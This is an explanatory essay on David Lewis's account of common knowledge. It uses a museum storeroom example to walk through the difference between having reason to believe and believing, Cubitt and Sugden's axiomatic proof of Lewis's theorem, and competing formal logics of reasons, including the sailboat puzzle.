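# Reasons to believe and the forming of beliefs: why shared evidence does not guarantee shared belief

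## What is the difference between having a reason to believe something and believing it?

A person has a reason to believe something when their evidence, together with their standards for drawing conclusions, supports it. They may still not believe it, because people often fail to take in evidence in front of them. The distinction matters most when several people have to act together, since each then needs beliefs about what the others believe. The American philosopher David Lewis relied on it in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people settle on shared practices such as driving on one side of the road.

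Suppose Mira and Tom work in the storeroom of a small museum. On Wednesday morning their manager pins up a notice saying that a crate will arrive on Friday at seven, two hours before they usually start, and that it takes two people to lift. Mira and Tom stand side by side in front of the notice, which is at eye level, while they wait for the kettle to boil. If both come in at seven on Friday, they will get the crate inside. If only one comes, the driver will take the crate away, and that person will have lost two hours' sleep for nothing.

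Both of them now have excellent evidence that the crate comes at seven, but it doesn't follow that either of them believes it. Tom may look at the notice without taking it in because he is thinking about his daughter's school play. Mira may start reading, then run to answer the phone before she finishes. Or Tom may read and believe the whole notice but not connect it with his knowledge that his usual bus gets him to work at nine. He then has reason to believe that he needs an earlier bus on Friday, but he hasn't thought of it.

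The two can make the same kind of mistake about each other's beliefs. Tom can take in the whole notice without asking himself whether the woman next to him has read it. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani (2026) trace adults' errors about what other people know and believe to failures in interpreting the premises, simulating the possibilities, and formulating a conclusion.

### Reasons, beliefs and the step between them

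Here p is the proposition that the crate arrives at seven on Friday. Person i has *reason to believe* p, written R_i p, when i's evidence and standards of inference support p, whether or not i believes it. *Actual belief*, written B_i p, is the mental state that guides what i does. *Belief formation* is the step from having a reason to believe p to believing it. At the kettle, Mira and Tom both have reason to believe p (R_M p and R_T p), but if Tom was daydreaming, he does not believe it (B_T p is false).

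Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, a reconstruction of Lewis's argument, describes reasons to believe as normative relations, not mental states. They concern what a person would be right to conclude, whatever is going on in the person's head, so Tom can have a reason that he has never noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) instead describes Lewis's reasons as "potential beliefs". The phrase is handy but could mislead, because it suggests that the person could always form the belief, and some propositions are too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. The psychologists De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, allow for this by using the term so that people can have reason to believe a heavily nested claim "even if cognitive limitations prevented them from explicitly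 believing it".

Lewis wrote that someone who has reason to believe a thing will come to believe it, "provided he has a sufficient degree of rationality". As Vromen explains, rationality here means only that a person turns reasons into beliefs, and it comes in degrees. It has nothing to do with maximising payoffs. Lewis's condition therefore comes close to just naming the gap between having a reason to believe something and believing it, without explaining how a person gets from one to the other.

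Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, draw nearly the same distinction under other names. A person has *propositional justification* when they have support available for a proposition, whether or not they believe it. A belief has *doxastic justification* when the person holds it because of that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Alice, whose evidence suggests that house prices will go up but who "has not processed this evidence". She has propositional justification but no belief on the matter. In *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, Silva and Oliveira credit the distinction to Roderick Firth, who wrote in 1978 of "warrant" rather than "justification". They imagine a person who is aware that Simon, a reliable man, has said he will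 be home. This person might never form the belief that Simon is home.

On the standard picture that Silva and Oliveira set out, a person's belief in p is doxastically justified when the person has sufficient reasons to believe p, believes it, and holds that belief in a way that is appropriately connected to those reasons. In Mira and Tom's case, having a reason to believe corresponds to propositional justification. A person can believe something without doxastic justification, for example on a whim.

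The connection between a belief and the reason it is based on is called the *basing relation*, and philosophers disagree about what it is. On causal accounts, the reason must cause the belief. On doxastic accounts, the person must believe that the reason is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* also covers theories that combine the two. Even a belief based on the right evidence may not be justified. Silva and Oliveira retell John Turri's story of two jurors who know the same facts about a defendant: he had a motive, he had threatened the victim, witnesses saw him at the scene, and his fingerprints were on the weapon. One juror reasons from those facts to his guilt. The other also reasons from them, but only because she has consulted tea leaves about whether such facts point to guilt. Both believe he did it, but only the first juror's belief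 is justified.

Whether Tom read the hour on the board or dreamt it makes little difference to getting the crate indoors on Friday morning, because he turns up at seven either way. But it matters to Mira on Wednesday. She can predict a belief that Tom forms from the notice, because she can see the notice too, but she can't predict a dream. It also matters if the plan changes. Silva and Oliveira mention Thomas Kelly's view that the real basis of a belief shows in the conditions under which the person would go on holding it. Suppose the manager crosses out "seven" and writes "eight", and Tom sees the correction. He will change his mind if he had relied on the notice, but he may well not if he had relied on the dream.

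Philosophers also disagree about whose powers of reasoning should set the limit on what a person's evidence supports. One answer is that a person has justification for whatever an ideally rational thinker would conclude. *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* (2023) argues that this answer is hard to reconcile with the widely held view that a justified belief requires propositional justification, because together they imply that some plausible beliefs are unjustified. The dispute affects the size of the gap between what a person has reason to believe and what they believe. Tom will always fall far short of believing everything a flawless logician could conclude from the board, but he may fall only slightly short of what he could work out himself with a little thought.

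### Beliefs about beliefs

Beliefs can be about other beliefs. The *order* of a belief is the number of layers of believing in it, so that a person who turns up twice counts twice. For Mira and Tom the first three orders are as follows:

- First order: Mira believes that the crate comes at seven (B_M p), and Tom believes that it does (B_T p).
- Second order: Mira believes that Tom believes it (B_M B_T p), and Tom believes that Mira believes it (B_T B_M p).
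- Third order: Mira believes that Tom believes that she believes it (B_M B_T B_M p), and Tom believes that Mira believes that he believes it (B_T B_M B_T p).

Reasons nest in the same way. R_M R_T p means that Mira has reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe p. At the kettle she does, because she can see him standing in front of the notice. To have reason to believe that Tom *believes* p (R_M B_T p), she also needs some grounds for thinking that he was paying attention.

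People can have third-order thoughts in everyday situations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Common Knowledge*, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. He knows he is at fault, and he can tell from her glare that she knows it too. He still says "It was my fault" because he wants her to know that he knows. Once he has said it, he has a third-order thought: he knows that she knows that he knows.

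A group has *iterated common knowledge* of p if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. (People can believe something false, but they can't know it.) This is a much stronger condition than *mutual* or *shared knowledge*, which requires only that everyone know p. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, illustrates the difference with a series of cases from the philosopher Dan Greco. The students in a class each win ten dollars if, without communicating, they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. In one version, the professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine and that it is lovely in the fall. "Maine" is then the obvious answer. In another version, she whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student still knows where she grew up, but "Maine" is no longer the obvious answer.

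The professor can go further and whisper to each student that she has told everyone, but that each of the other students thinks they are the only student who knows. Everyone then knows that everyone knows the fact, but it still isn't public in the way it was when she announced it. It seems that, for any order of knowledge, she could whisper something that gives the students knowledge of that order but not of the next.

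If the manager instead told Mira and Tom about the crate in separate sealed envelopes, Mira would have reason to believe that it comes at seven, but no reason to believe that Tom had heard about it. The notice on the board does give her that reason, so if she still has no belief about what Tom thinks, she has failed to form one that her evidence supports. Someone who saw her stay in bed on Friday couldn't tell which had happened, but the remedies differ. She needs more evidence if she only got the envelope, whereas if she saw the notice, she needs to think about the evidence she already has.

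Lederman is cautious about how much the whispers prove, and one of his doubts concerns belief formation. A student may not understand a sentence like "I told everyone that I told everyone that I'm from Maine", or may wonder whether the other students understood it. Readers who judge that the class lacks some high order of knowledge may be reacting to this difficulty. If so, the students lack the ability to work out what they have heard, and more whispers won't help.

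Yet iterated common knowledge can fail even for people who reason perfectly. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss another of Lederman's puzzles, in which two ideal reasoners, each in full view of the other, look at a sailboat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. They win money if they both press a button and the mast is taller than the 100-centimetre mast of a toy boat they have just seen. Both know that eyesight is inexact, say with a margin of error of ten centimetres. If the mast looks 300 centimetres tall to one of them, then for all he knows it looks 290 to her. If it did look 290 to her, then for all she would know it looks 280 to him. After twenty such steps the chain reaches 100, so the two lack iterated common knowledge that the sailboat's mast is taller than the toy's, even though anyone would call that fact public.

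Bozdag and Roy conclude that publicity consists instead in an endless series of *reasons* to believe, and Lewis had shown how a single shared situation can generate such a series. The sailboat example doesn't undermine this account, because a person can have good reason to believe that a mast is taller than 100 centimetres without having ruled out every chain of possibilities on which someone thinks otherwise. The account seems a good explanation of what makes an event public, but it doesn't establish what the two players, Roman and Columba, would believe if they were ordinary people with other things on their minds.

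### Why coordination depends on belief

If Mira could lift the crate by herself, she would need only a first-order belief. Because she can't, she has to estimate what Tom will do. Suppose each of them gets 1 if both come at seven, −2 for coming alone, and 0 for arriving at nine as usual. If Mira thinks Tom will come early with probability q, her expected value from coming early is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2. This is better than arriving at nine only if q is above two-thirds.

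The value of q rises if she believes that Tom has read the notice and thinks it likely enough that she will come, since he faces the same sum. Her own certainty about the crate does not raise it. How likely he thinks she is to come depends on what he thinks she believes about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Common Knowledge* describes the same regress with Liz and Robert, a couple who have lost each other in a four-floor department store. Any floor would do, provided that both go there. Robert should try the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, and she will go there only if she expects him to. So he has to form an expectation about what she expects, and then about what she expects him to expect.

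At every order, a person's calculation uses what she actually believes. Mira's q is her own estimate, though her evidence may justify a much higher one. Suppose that the notice, and Tom's standing right in front of it, give her overwhelming reason to expect him. If she has never drawn that conclusion, she still sleeps until eight. Vromen makes this point about Lewis's theory in general, arguing that only actual beliefs can shape behaviour and that a theory that explains coordination through reasons must therefore also explain how people turn those reasons into beliefs.

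De Freitas and colleagues hold that people need common knowledge, at least of a tacit kind, to coordinate. A driver has to know that the rule is to keep right, and also that the other drivers know it. De Freitas and colleagues grant that corals release their eggs and sperm in unison under the full moon, presumably without beliefs about other corals, so coordination as such doesn't require beliefs about beliefs. Lederman is more doubtful that people need common knowledge to coordinate. In some formal games, no finite number of orders of knowledge is enough for rational players, but he suggests that students in the four-hundredth version of the Maine game might well manage to write down the same state.

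Two or three orders of belief would probably be enough for Mira and Tom. But somebody has to form the belief at each order, and a ringing phone can prevent the third as easily as the first. The question is what lies between evidence that is available to everyone and belief that everyone shares. It arises both for people like Mira and Tom and for AI agents that run on language models, which can use more or less computation while they answer (their *test-time compute*).

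## How does one public event give everyone endless reasons about each other's reasons?

The professor needs a new whisper to her students for each new order of knowledge, but the museum manager needs to pin up only one notice. Once it is up, Mira has reason to believe that the crate comes at seven, that Tom has reason to believe it, that Tom has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it, and so on without end. Lewis wanted to explain how a single event could produce this endless list without assuming the list from the start. He argued that it follows from three conditions on the event and a premise about the people. His argument was informal and skipped a step, and two economists, Cubitt and Sugden (2003), rebuilt it as a formal proof in *Common knowledge, salience and convention*.

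### A basis for common knowledge

Lewis's definition begins with a state of affairs, A. For the storeroom, let A be the whole scene at the kettle: the notice hangs at eye level, and Mira and Tom are standing side by side in front of it, in full view of each other. As before, p is the proposition that the crate arrives at seven on Friday. On Lewis's definition, it is common knowledge in a group that p if some A holds and meets three conditions:

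- C1: Everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds.
- C2: A indicates to everyone in the group that everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds.
- C3: A indicates to everyone in the group that p.

Lewis called any such A a *basis* for common knowledge that p. "Indicates" is a technical term, but on a first reading it can be taken to mean "is good evidence."

The scene at the kettle meets the conditions. Mira and Tom can both see, so each has reason to believe that they are standing together in front of the notice (C1). Anyone with reason to believe that the two are standing there, in full view of each other, also has reason to believe that each of them has reason to believe it (C2). A notice from their manager with "Friday, 7:00" on it is good evidence that the crate comes at seven (C3). Cubitt and Sugden call a state of affairs *self-revealing* if it meets C1 and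 *public* if it meets C2. In *Engineering Social Order in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cranefield (2024) adds the label *objective* for C3.

A has to include where the two people are standing. If it were only the fact that a notice hangs on the board, C2 would fail, because that fact is no evidence that Tom has been anywhere near the board. A doesn't have to include what either person is thinking, so it is still a basis even if Tom is thinking only about the school play. Bozdag and Roy call Lewis's account "externalist" in flavour because it refers to people's shared surroundings and not to their mental states.

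### The word "thereby"

In Lewis's definition, A *indicates* p to Mira if having reason to believe that A held would give her reason to believe p. In his example, one person tells another that he will come back tomorrow to continue their conversation, and this indicates that he will come back. Cubitt and Sugden use a flash of lightning, which indicates to the people in a room that they will soon hear thunder.

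Vromen explains why we can't drop "thereby" and read the definition as the "if … then" of textbook logic, the *material implication*, which is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. Suppose Oskar, the night guard, is asleep at home and has no reason to believe that A holds. Then "if Oskar has reason to believe A, he has reason to believe that the crate contains a tiger" is true, and the scene at the kettle would indicate to Oskar that there is a tiger in the crate. Vromen treats this as a minor problem, because Lewis only uses the term for people who do have reason to believe A.

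The more serious problem is that A would indicate to Mira everything she has reason to believe anyway. Suppose she remembers leaving her iron on at home. "If she has reason to believe A, she has reason to believe that the iron is on" is then true simply because its second half is true, so a notice about a crate would indicate to her that her iron is on.

The word "thereby" rules this out, because her reason to believe that the iron is on has nothing to do with the notice. On Cubitt and Sugden's reading, Mira's reason to believe A has to *provide* her reason to believe p, which means that the standards of reasoning she accepts include a rule taking her from A to p. The rule needn't be deductive. The notice doesn't guarantee that a crate will arrive, and Mira is relying on what she knows about notices, managers and deliveries.

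### Shared standards, and a missing step

The same scene can indicate different things to different people because they know different things. Lewis wrote that what A indicates to someone depends on that person's "inductive standards and background information". He therefore needed a premise about how far people share these, which his three conditions don't supply.

To see that they don't, suppose the notice reads "Crate on Friday at the Rotterdam hour". A storekeeper, now retired, used that phrase for seven o'clock. He explained it to Mira and Tom separately and told neither that the other knew. Mira and Tom stand in front of the notice as before. Each has reason to believe that they are both there, the scene indicates to each that the other has reason to believe this too, and it indicates to each that the crate comes at seven. So C1, C2 and C3 all hold. But Mira has no reason to believe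 that Tom can make sense of the phrase, so although both have reason to believe p, the list goes no further.

In this case the two share the relevant background information but have no reason to believe that they share it. Lewis adds the premise that people do have this reason. Their standards and information needn't match exactly, only "nearly enough" for everyone to draw the same conclusions from A. Bozdag and Roy point out that such a premise has to cover common-sense inferences that could be mistaken, as well as logic. Two people who make no logical errors could therefore still disagree about what a siren is evidence of.

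From here Lewis moved quickly. Suppose that A indicates p to Mira, that A also indicates to her that Tom has reason to believe A, and that she has reason to believe that Tom shares her standards and background information. Then, Lewis concluded, A indicates to her that Tom has reason to believe p. Vromen isolates the principle behind this move and labels it S:

- S: Suppose A indicates x to i. If A also indicates to i that j has reason to believe A, then it indicates to i that j has reason to believe x.

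The argument depends on S because S is what adds another person's reason to the front of a proposition. S is plausible, but Lewis didn't derive it from his definition of indication or from anything he wrote about shared standards. S needs a derivation because Mira's reason to believe that Tom thinks as she does may come from years of working with him, while the conclusion of S is about what one particular scene indicates to her. Lewis doesn't explain how her general reason about Tom leads to that conclusion.

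Cubitt and Sugden supply the explanation with explicit axioms. Write "A ind_M p" for "A indicates p to Mira". Let i and j be any members of the group, possibly the same one, and let x be any proposition. Three axioms are enough:

- A1: If A ind_i x and R_i A, then R_i x.
- C4: If A ind_i x, then R_i (A ind_j x).
- A6: If A ind_i R_j A and R_i (A ind_j x), then A ind_i R_j x.

A1 lets us move from an indication to a reason. If the scene at the kettle indicates p to Mira, and she has reason to believe that the scene is as described, then she has reason to believe p. Lewis called this "detachment" and drew it directly from his definition.

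C4 formalizes the premise about shared standards. Under C4, whatever the scene indicates to Mira, she has reason to believe it also indicates to Tom. This is the axiom that fails in the case of the Rotterdam hour.

The scene indicates to Mira that Tom has reason to believe A, and she has reason to believe that A indicates p to him. By A6, the scene therefore indicates to her that he has reason to believe p. Cubitt and Sugden note that the only deductive reasoning here is Mira's. She doesn't need any reason to believe that Tom is good at logic.

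S follows in two steps. If A indicates x to Mira, then by C4 she has reason to believe that A indicates x to Tom. If A also indicates to her that Tom has reason to believe A, then by A6 it indicates to her that Tom has reason to believe x.

The axioms also show how serious a problem the material reading of indication would cause. On that reading, the scene indicates to Mira that her iron is on. By C4 she would have reason to believe that it indicates this to Tom, and by A6 and A1 she would have reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe that her iron is on. The same steps would give her reason to ascribe all her other private worries to Tom.

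### The proof

Here is the argument from Mira's side, up to the third order. Tom's side is the same with the names exchanged.

First order:

1. R_M A (from C1)
2. A ind_M p (from C3)
3. R_M p (from 1 and 2, by A1)

Second order:

4. R_M (A ind_T p) (from 2, by C4)
5. A ind_M R_T A (from C2)
6. A ind_M R_T p (from 4 and 5, by A6)
7. R_M R_T p (from 1 and 6, by A1)

Third order:

8. A ind_M R_M p (as in 4 to 6, but with Mira in Tom's place)
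9. R_M (A ind_T R_M p) (from 8, by C4)
10. A ind_M R_T R_M p (from 5 and 9, by A6)
11. R_M R_T R_M p (from 1 and 10, by A1)

Line 3 is the fact that Mira has reason to believe the crate comes at seven. To reach line 7, she also needs the notice to be evidence about Tom. The scene indicates to her that Tom has reason to believe he is standing in front of the notice (line 5), and she has reason to believe that he would draw the same conclusion from it as she does (line 4).

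Line 8 concerns what the scene indicates to Mira about her *own* reasons. C2's "everyone" includes her, so the scene indicates to Mira that she herself has reason to believe A. The third order can't simply start from Tom's counterpart of line 6, which is that A indicates R_M p to Tom, because the proof has to establish that Mira has reason to believe this fact about Tom. C4 gives her such reasons only from what the scene indicates to her. So the proof first establishes that the scene indicates R_M p to Mira, and then uses C4 to give her reason to believe that it indicates the same to Tom.

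Lewis worked through the first few orders and left the rest to the reader, as did Cubitt and Sugden. But a few steps followed by "and so on" don't prove the result for every order. Vromen completes the argument by mathematical induction, which goes as follows in Cubitt and Sugden's terms.

Take the collection of propositions that starts with p and contains R_M x and R_T x whenever it contains x. We can show by induction that A indicates every proposition in this collection to both Mira and Tom. For p, this is C3. Suppose that A indicates some x in the collection to both of them, and let i and j each be either Mira or Tom. By C4, i has reason to believe that A indicates x to j. By C2, A indicates to i that j has reason to believe A. So by A6, A indicates R_j x to i. The result therefore holds for R_M x and R_T x whenever it holds for x, and so it holds for the whole collection. By C1, Mira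 and Tom both have reason to believe A, so by A1 they both have reason to believe every proposition in the collection, which means they have *common reason to believe* p.

The induction runs on indications. Reasons such as R_M R_T p drop out at each order, but nothing further comes from them, because C4 and A6 need to know what A indicates. (Anyone checking this against Vromen's printed copy of Cubitt and Sugden's proof should know that four of its line references are wrong. One of them derives the third order from a bare reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* has the right references at those steps.)

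So one notice can replace endless whispers because the scene indicates, among other things, that everyone has reason to believe that the scene holds. The proof uses C2 again at every order, and the manager never has to add anything. The number of people makes no difference either. If ten members of staff had crowded round the board, the same few premises would yield all thousand propositions of the form R_i R_j R_k p and all million at the sixth order, counting those in which someone has reasons about their own reasons.

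Vromen interprets "A indicates x to i" as "i has a reason to believe that A implies x". This lets him derive A1 and A6 from a weak logic instead of assuming them as axioms. The logic requires only that people have reason to believe a few elementary principles, such as that if one thing implies a second and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third. C4 is still an assumption, so someone who doubts the theorem's conclusion about a real group should look hardest at C4 and at whether the scene meets C1 to C3.

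C4 is also stronger than it looks, because the proof needs it to hold for infinitely many propositions, namely p, R_T p, R_M R_T p, and so on. Cranefield asks how anybody could check them all in a finite time. Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt (2024), in *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*, give an answer for software agents that explicitly represent other agents' perceptions, beliefs and rules of inference. Such an agent keeps a model of what "any fool" present would perceive and believe, and inside it a second model of what any fool would take any other fool to perceive and believe. Cranefield and colleagues proved that if the two models match, the version of C4 that their proof needs holds at every order, so the agent never has to build a third model. They tried the method on a treason trial in classical Athens, in which the prosecutor argued that the fate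 of traitors was common knowledge because a monument in the Agora recorded it. Their program reached the prosecutor's conclusion with two levels of modelling.

Something similar seems reasonable for Mira. If she has reason to believe that Tom reads notices as she does, and that he has the same reason about her, it is hard to see what new difference between them could appear at the ninth order. But Lewis's phrase "nearly enough" leaves some room for doubt. Two people whose standards differ slightly may agree on what a notice indicates about a crate but disagree on what it indicates about someone's reasons about someone else's reasons. The proof also treats a reason as something a person either has or lacks, and ignores how strong it is.

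### Reasons that nobody has thought about

No line of the proof contains a B. Its premises describe a scene, what the scene indicates, and what people have reason to believe, and its conclusion is a list of further things they have reason to believe. In a passage that Vromen quotes, Lewis described the list as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Mira's evidence and standards give her reason to believe R_T R_M p whether or not she works it out, just as the sum of 48,271 and 9,916 is fixed whether or not anyone adds them. To derive what she actually believes, Lewis needed further premises about how rational she is and how rational she has reason to think Tom is.

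This is also why the endless list of reasons is harmless. Nobody could think infinitely many separate thoughts, but having infinitely many reasons doesn't require that, because a person can have a reason without thinking anything.

In *Common reasoning in games*, Cubitt and Sugden (2014) treat Lewis's theory of common knowledge as part of an account of how people *reason* about one another's reasoning. They contrast it with the approach that the game theorist Robert Aumann made standard, which specifies what each player knows in each possible state of the world but not how the players found it out. Lewis's premises do supply the steps of such reasoning, since Mira could make the inferences in lines 4 to 7, in that order, if she stopped to wonder about Tom. This reading is compatible with Lewis's point here, because the proof establishes that her standards permit each inference and would be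 equally sound if she never made any.

Lewis didn't always keep reasons and beliefs apart. Vromen noticed that at one point in *Convention* Lewis writes "I believe that you share my inductive standards", where his argument requires "I have reason to believe". Vromen attributes this to a slip of the pen, surely correctly, since the rest of the argument is about reasons. The wording matters because if the premise were about belief, the theorem would apply only to people who had formed a view about each other's standards, and Mira has probably never thought about Tom's.

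The theorem also doesn't guarantee that p is true. Suppose the manager misread the haulier's email, and the crate is really coming at eight. The notice still gives Mira and Tom reason to believe that it comes at seven, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe so, and so on. Lewis's 1969 definition makes it "common knowledge" between them that the crate arrives at seven, even though it doesn't and one or both of them may have no opinion on the matter. In a footnote to his 1978 essay "Truth in Fiction", Lewis recommended the definition in *Convention* but called the name "unfortunate", because what it covers need not be known and may even be false. Most writers on Lewis have kept the name, though some now call it "common reason to believe".

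## What exactly is a reason to believe, and how strong must it be?

Lewis's theorem is about statements like R_M p, and its proof works for any reading of R_M that obeys the axioms. So the proof does not determine what Mira has when she has reason to believe that the crate comes at seven. Three formal accounts differ on this, and two test cases show how.

One test is a *tautology*, a statement true by logic alone, such as "the crate comes at seven or it doesn't". There are infinitely many, and most are too long for anyone to read. Does Mira have reason to believe them all? The other test comes from John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, while Republicans tend not to be. Does someone who knows this have reason to believe that Nixon was a pacifist, that he wasn't, or both?

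### Logics, worlds and pieces of evidence

On Cubitt and Sugden's definition, Mira has reason to believe p if p is true in the "logic of reasoning" she endorses, meaning that p is either self-evident in that logic or derivable by its rules from propositions that are. Observation can make a proposition self-evident, and the rules can be inductive, so seeing the notice and having a rule about trusting managers' notices are enough to give her reason to believe p. In their 2014 paper, Cubitt and Sugden require such a logic to be consistent and to include every valid deductive inference.

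On this reading, Mira has reason to believe every tautology, and nobody can have reason to believe both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't, because a consistent logic never yields both. Vromen objects to both results. People do seem to have conflicting reasons. Lewis held that a sufficiently rational person comes to believe whatever she has reason to believe, so on Cubitt and Sugden's reading people would believe every tautology that isn't too hard to work out. Vromen doubts that they do, which seems fair. "If the kettle is on, then the kettle is on or the moon is made of cheese" is easy to work out, but Mira has surely never thought about it. This may be more of a problem for Lewis's remark about rationality than for the definition, since people don't draw every easy conclusion.

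The philosopher Giacomo Sillari (2005), in *A logical framework for convention*, uses possible worlds instead. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and for each person some worlds are *accessible*, which roughly means that they fit her evidence. Mira has reason to believe p if p is true in every world accessible to her. Tautologies are true in all worlds, so she has reason to believe all of them. Sillari accepts this, because people can have reason to believe what logic dictates without believing it. (To get from reasons to beliefs, Sillari adds a list of the propositions each person is aware of.)

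The Nixon case is a problem for this account. No world contains a contradiction, so "Nixon was a pacifist" and "Nixon wasn't a pacifist" can both be true in every accessible world only if there are no accessible worlds. But then every statement is true in all accessible worlds, because there is none where it is false, and the person has reason to believe every statement, however absurd.

Vromen found a worse problem in Sillari's treatment of indication. Two of the principles conflict:

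- B3: If R_i x, and x indicates y to i, then R_i y.
- S2: In any world, x indicates y to i exactly when R_i x and the material implication "if x then y" are both true there.

B3 is Lewis's principle of detachment. Vromen states the counterexample in letters, but a concrete version is easier to follow. The notice hangs on the board in two worlds, w and v, but it is raining in Lima in w, the actual world, and dry there in v. Mira knows nothing about the weather in Peru, so both worlds are accessible to her from w.

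1. The notice hangs on the board in both worlds, so in w Mira has reason to believe that it does.
2. In w, "if the notice hangs on the board, it is raining in Lima" is true, because its second half is true.
3. By S2, the notice indicates to Mira in w that it is raining in Lima.
4. By B3, she has reason to believe in w that it is raining in Lima.
5. But Lima is dry in v, which is accessible to her, so she has no such reason.

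Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The same argument works for any truth, not just the rain, so B3 and S2 together would give Mira reason to believe every truth. S2 is wrong because it makes indication depend on what is true, when it should depend on what Mira's evidence supports. Vromen sees no obvious repair, since B3 comes directly from Lewis, and Sillari's proof of the theorem needs S2. Requiring "if x then y" to be true in all of Mira's accessible worlds would remove the conflict, but the theorem would then need a new proof.

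Vromen's own account treats reasons as things that we can name and compare. Lewis's wording suggests this. When he says that A indicates to one person that another has reason to believe something, he adds in brackets which reason it is, namely the other person's reason to believe that A holds. In Vromen's notation, r :_i x means that r is a reason for i to believe x, and R_i x means that there is at least one such r. Reasons combine by the *application rule*:

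- If s :_i (x → y) and t :_i x, then s·t :_i y.

Let t be the sight of the notice, which is Mira's reason to believe that A holds. Let s be her experience of notices and managers, which is her reason to believe that A implies p, where p is the claim that the crate comes at seven. Then s·t, which combines the two, is her reason to believe p. Because s·t contains t, it captures Lewis's "thereby".

The rule comes from *justification logic*, which logicians first developed for reasoning about mathematical proofs. New information can defeat a reason but not a proof, so Vromen leaves out an operation of justification logic that would make reasons undefeatable too.

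This logic doesn't require people to have reasons to believe every tautology, since the proof of Lewis's theorem uses only a few elementary ones. It also allows a person to have contradictory reasons. For example, Nixon's religion is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and his party is a reason to believe that he wasn't.

This tolerance creates a problem. Since reasons combine, someone with both reasons also has a reason to believe that Nixon both was and wasn't a pacifist. If she has learnt that a contradiction implies everything, she then has a reason to believe anything, including the claim about the giraffe. The problem doesn't arise for someone who hasn't learnt this rule.

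### Some reason, or reason on balance

Much of the disagreement about Nixon comes from the word "a" in "a reason to believe". Vromen takes Mira to have reason to believe p if anything in her evidence counts in favour of p, whereas Cubitt and Sugden require that her standards lead her to p. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* if it counts in favour of something but other considerations could outweigh it.

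Lewis seems to need more than pro tanto reasons. Suppose a sufficiently rational person believes whatever she has reason to believe. If pro tanto reasons are enough, then a perfectly rational person believes both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't. Or suppose the haulier's delivery slip hangs next to the manager's notice and gives the time as eight. With pro tanto reasons, Lewis's theorem yields one endless list of reasons for seven and another for eight, and Mira still doesn't know when to set her alarm. What she has reason to believe *on balance* depends on which piece of paper is more trustworthy.

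None of the three logics lets us say that Mira has reason on balance to believe p whenever her evidence makes p at least, say, 90 per cent likely. Suppose her evidence makes it 92 per cent likely that the notice is up to date, and 92 per cent likely that *if* it is up to date, the crate comes at seven. Both claims meet the threshold. But each has an 8 per cent chance of being false, and those chances can add up, so the crate's coming at seven may be only 84 per cent likely. The application rule then fails, and so do the corresponding rules in Sillari's logic and in Cubitt and Sugden's.

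The same thing happens with any threshold below 100 per cent. One way to avoid this is to require certainty, so that Mira has reason to believe only what her evidence puts beyond all doubt.

### The sailboat

Certainty is far too much to require, even when two people are looking at something obvious. In the sailboat case, the players Roman and Columba are looking at a 300-centimetre mast, but a ten-centimetre margin of error is enough to prevent them from having iterated common knowledge that it is taller than 100 centimetres. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) uses a margin closer to what psychologists have measured.

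Lederman supposes that when two masts differ in height by 3 per cent, people can tell which is taller 80 per cent of the time. That isn't reliable enough for knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time will land heads on the next toss. So if the mast looks 300 centimetres tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 to Columba. Each further step of the chain takes off another 3 per cent, and the thirty-seventh gives 300 × 0.97³⁷, or about 97 centimetres. For all either player knows, the mast is as tall as it looks, so a thirty-eighth step goes from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is. The players therefore lack thirty-eighth-order knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres.

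The philosopher Timothy Williamson earlier used a similar chain to argue that people can know something without knowing that they know it. His argument assumes that knowledge always requires a margin for error. Lederman's argument doesn't, and it works even if Roman and Columba know their own minds perfectly, so long as each is slightly unsure how the mast looks to the other.

Lederman counts Lewis among the writers who are committed to saying that, for ideal reasoners, anything public is iterated common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy defend a Lewisian account of publicity by arguing that someone can have reason to believe a proposition without having ruled out its opposite. In the example with the ten-centimetre margin, Roman can't rule out that the mast is 290 centimetres tall. He also has reason to believe that if it is 290, then Columba has reason to believe that it is between 280 and 300.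 To drop the "if", he would need reason to believe that the mast is 290 centimetres tall, and he has none. So the chain of reasons never starts, even though the chain of heights that nobody has ruled out continues below 100 centimetres.

Bozdag and Roy back this up with a model that ranks possible worlds by how plausible a person's evidence makes them. Roman *knows* what is true in every world his evidence leaves open, but he has *reason to believe* whatever is true in the most plausible of those worlds. For both players, the most plausible world is the one with a 300-centimetre mast. Less plausible worlds spread out on either side, at 290 and 310, then 280 and 320, in a diagram that Bozdag and Roy call a butterfly. For the players to have iterated knowledge of a claim, it must be true in the worlds all the way out along the wings, but their reasons to believe things about each other's reasons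 depend only on the world at the centre.

This avoids the trouble with probabilities. If two propositions are true in all the most plausible worlds, so is anything that follows from them, so reasons can combine without being certainties. But everyone again has reason to believe every tautology. In the model, both players also have reason to believe that the mast is *exactly* 300 centimetres tall, which nobody could tell by looking. Bozdag and Roy don't offer it as a general account of reasons, and the informal argument needs only the weaker claim that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres. A sceptic would do better to question their assumption that the players' shared surroundings meet C1 and C2.

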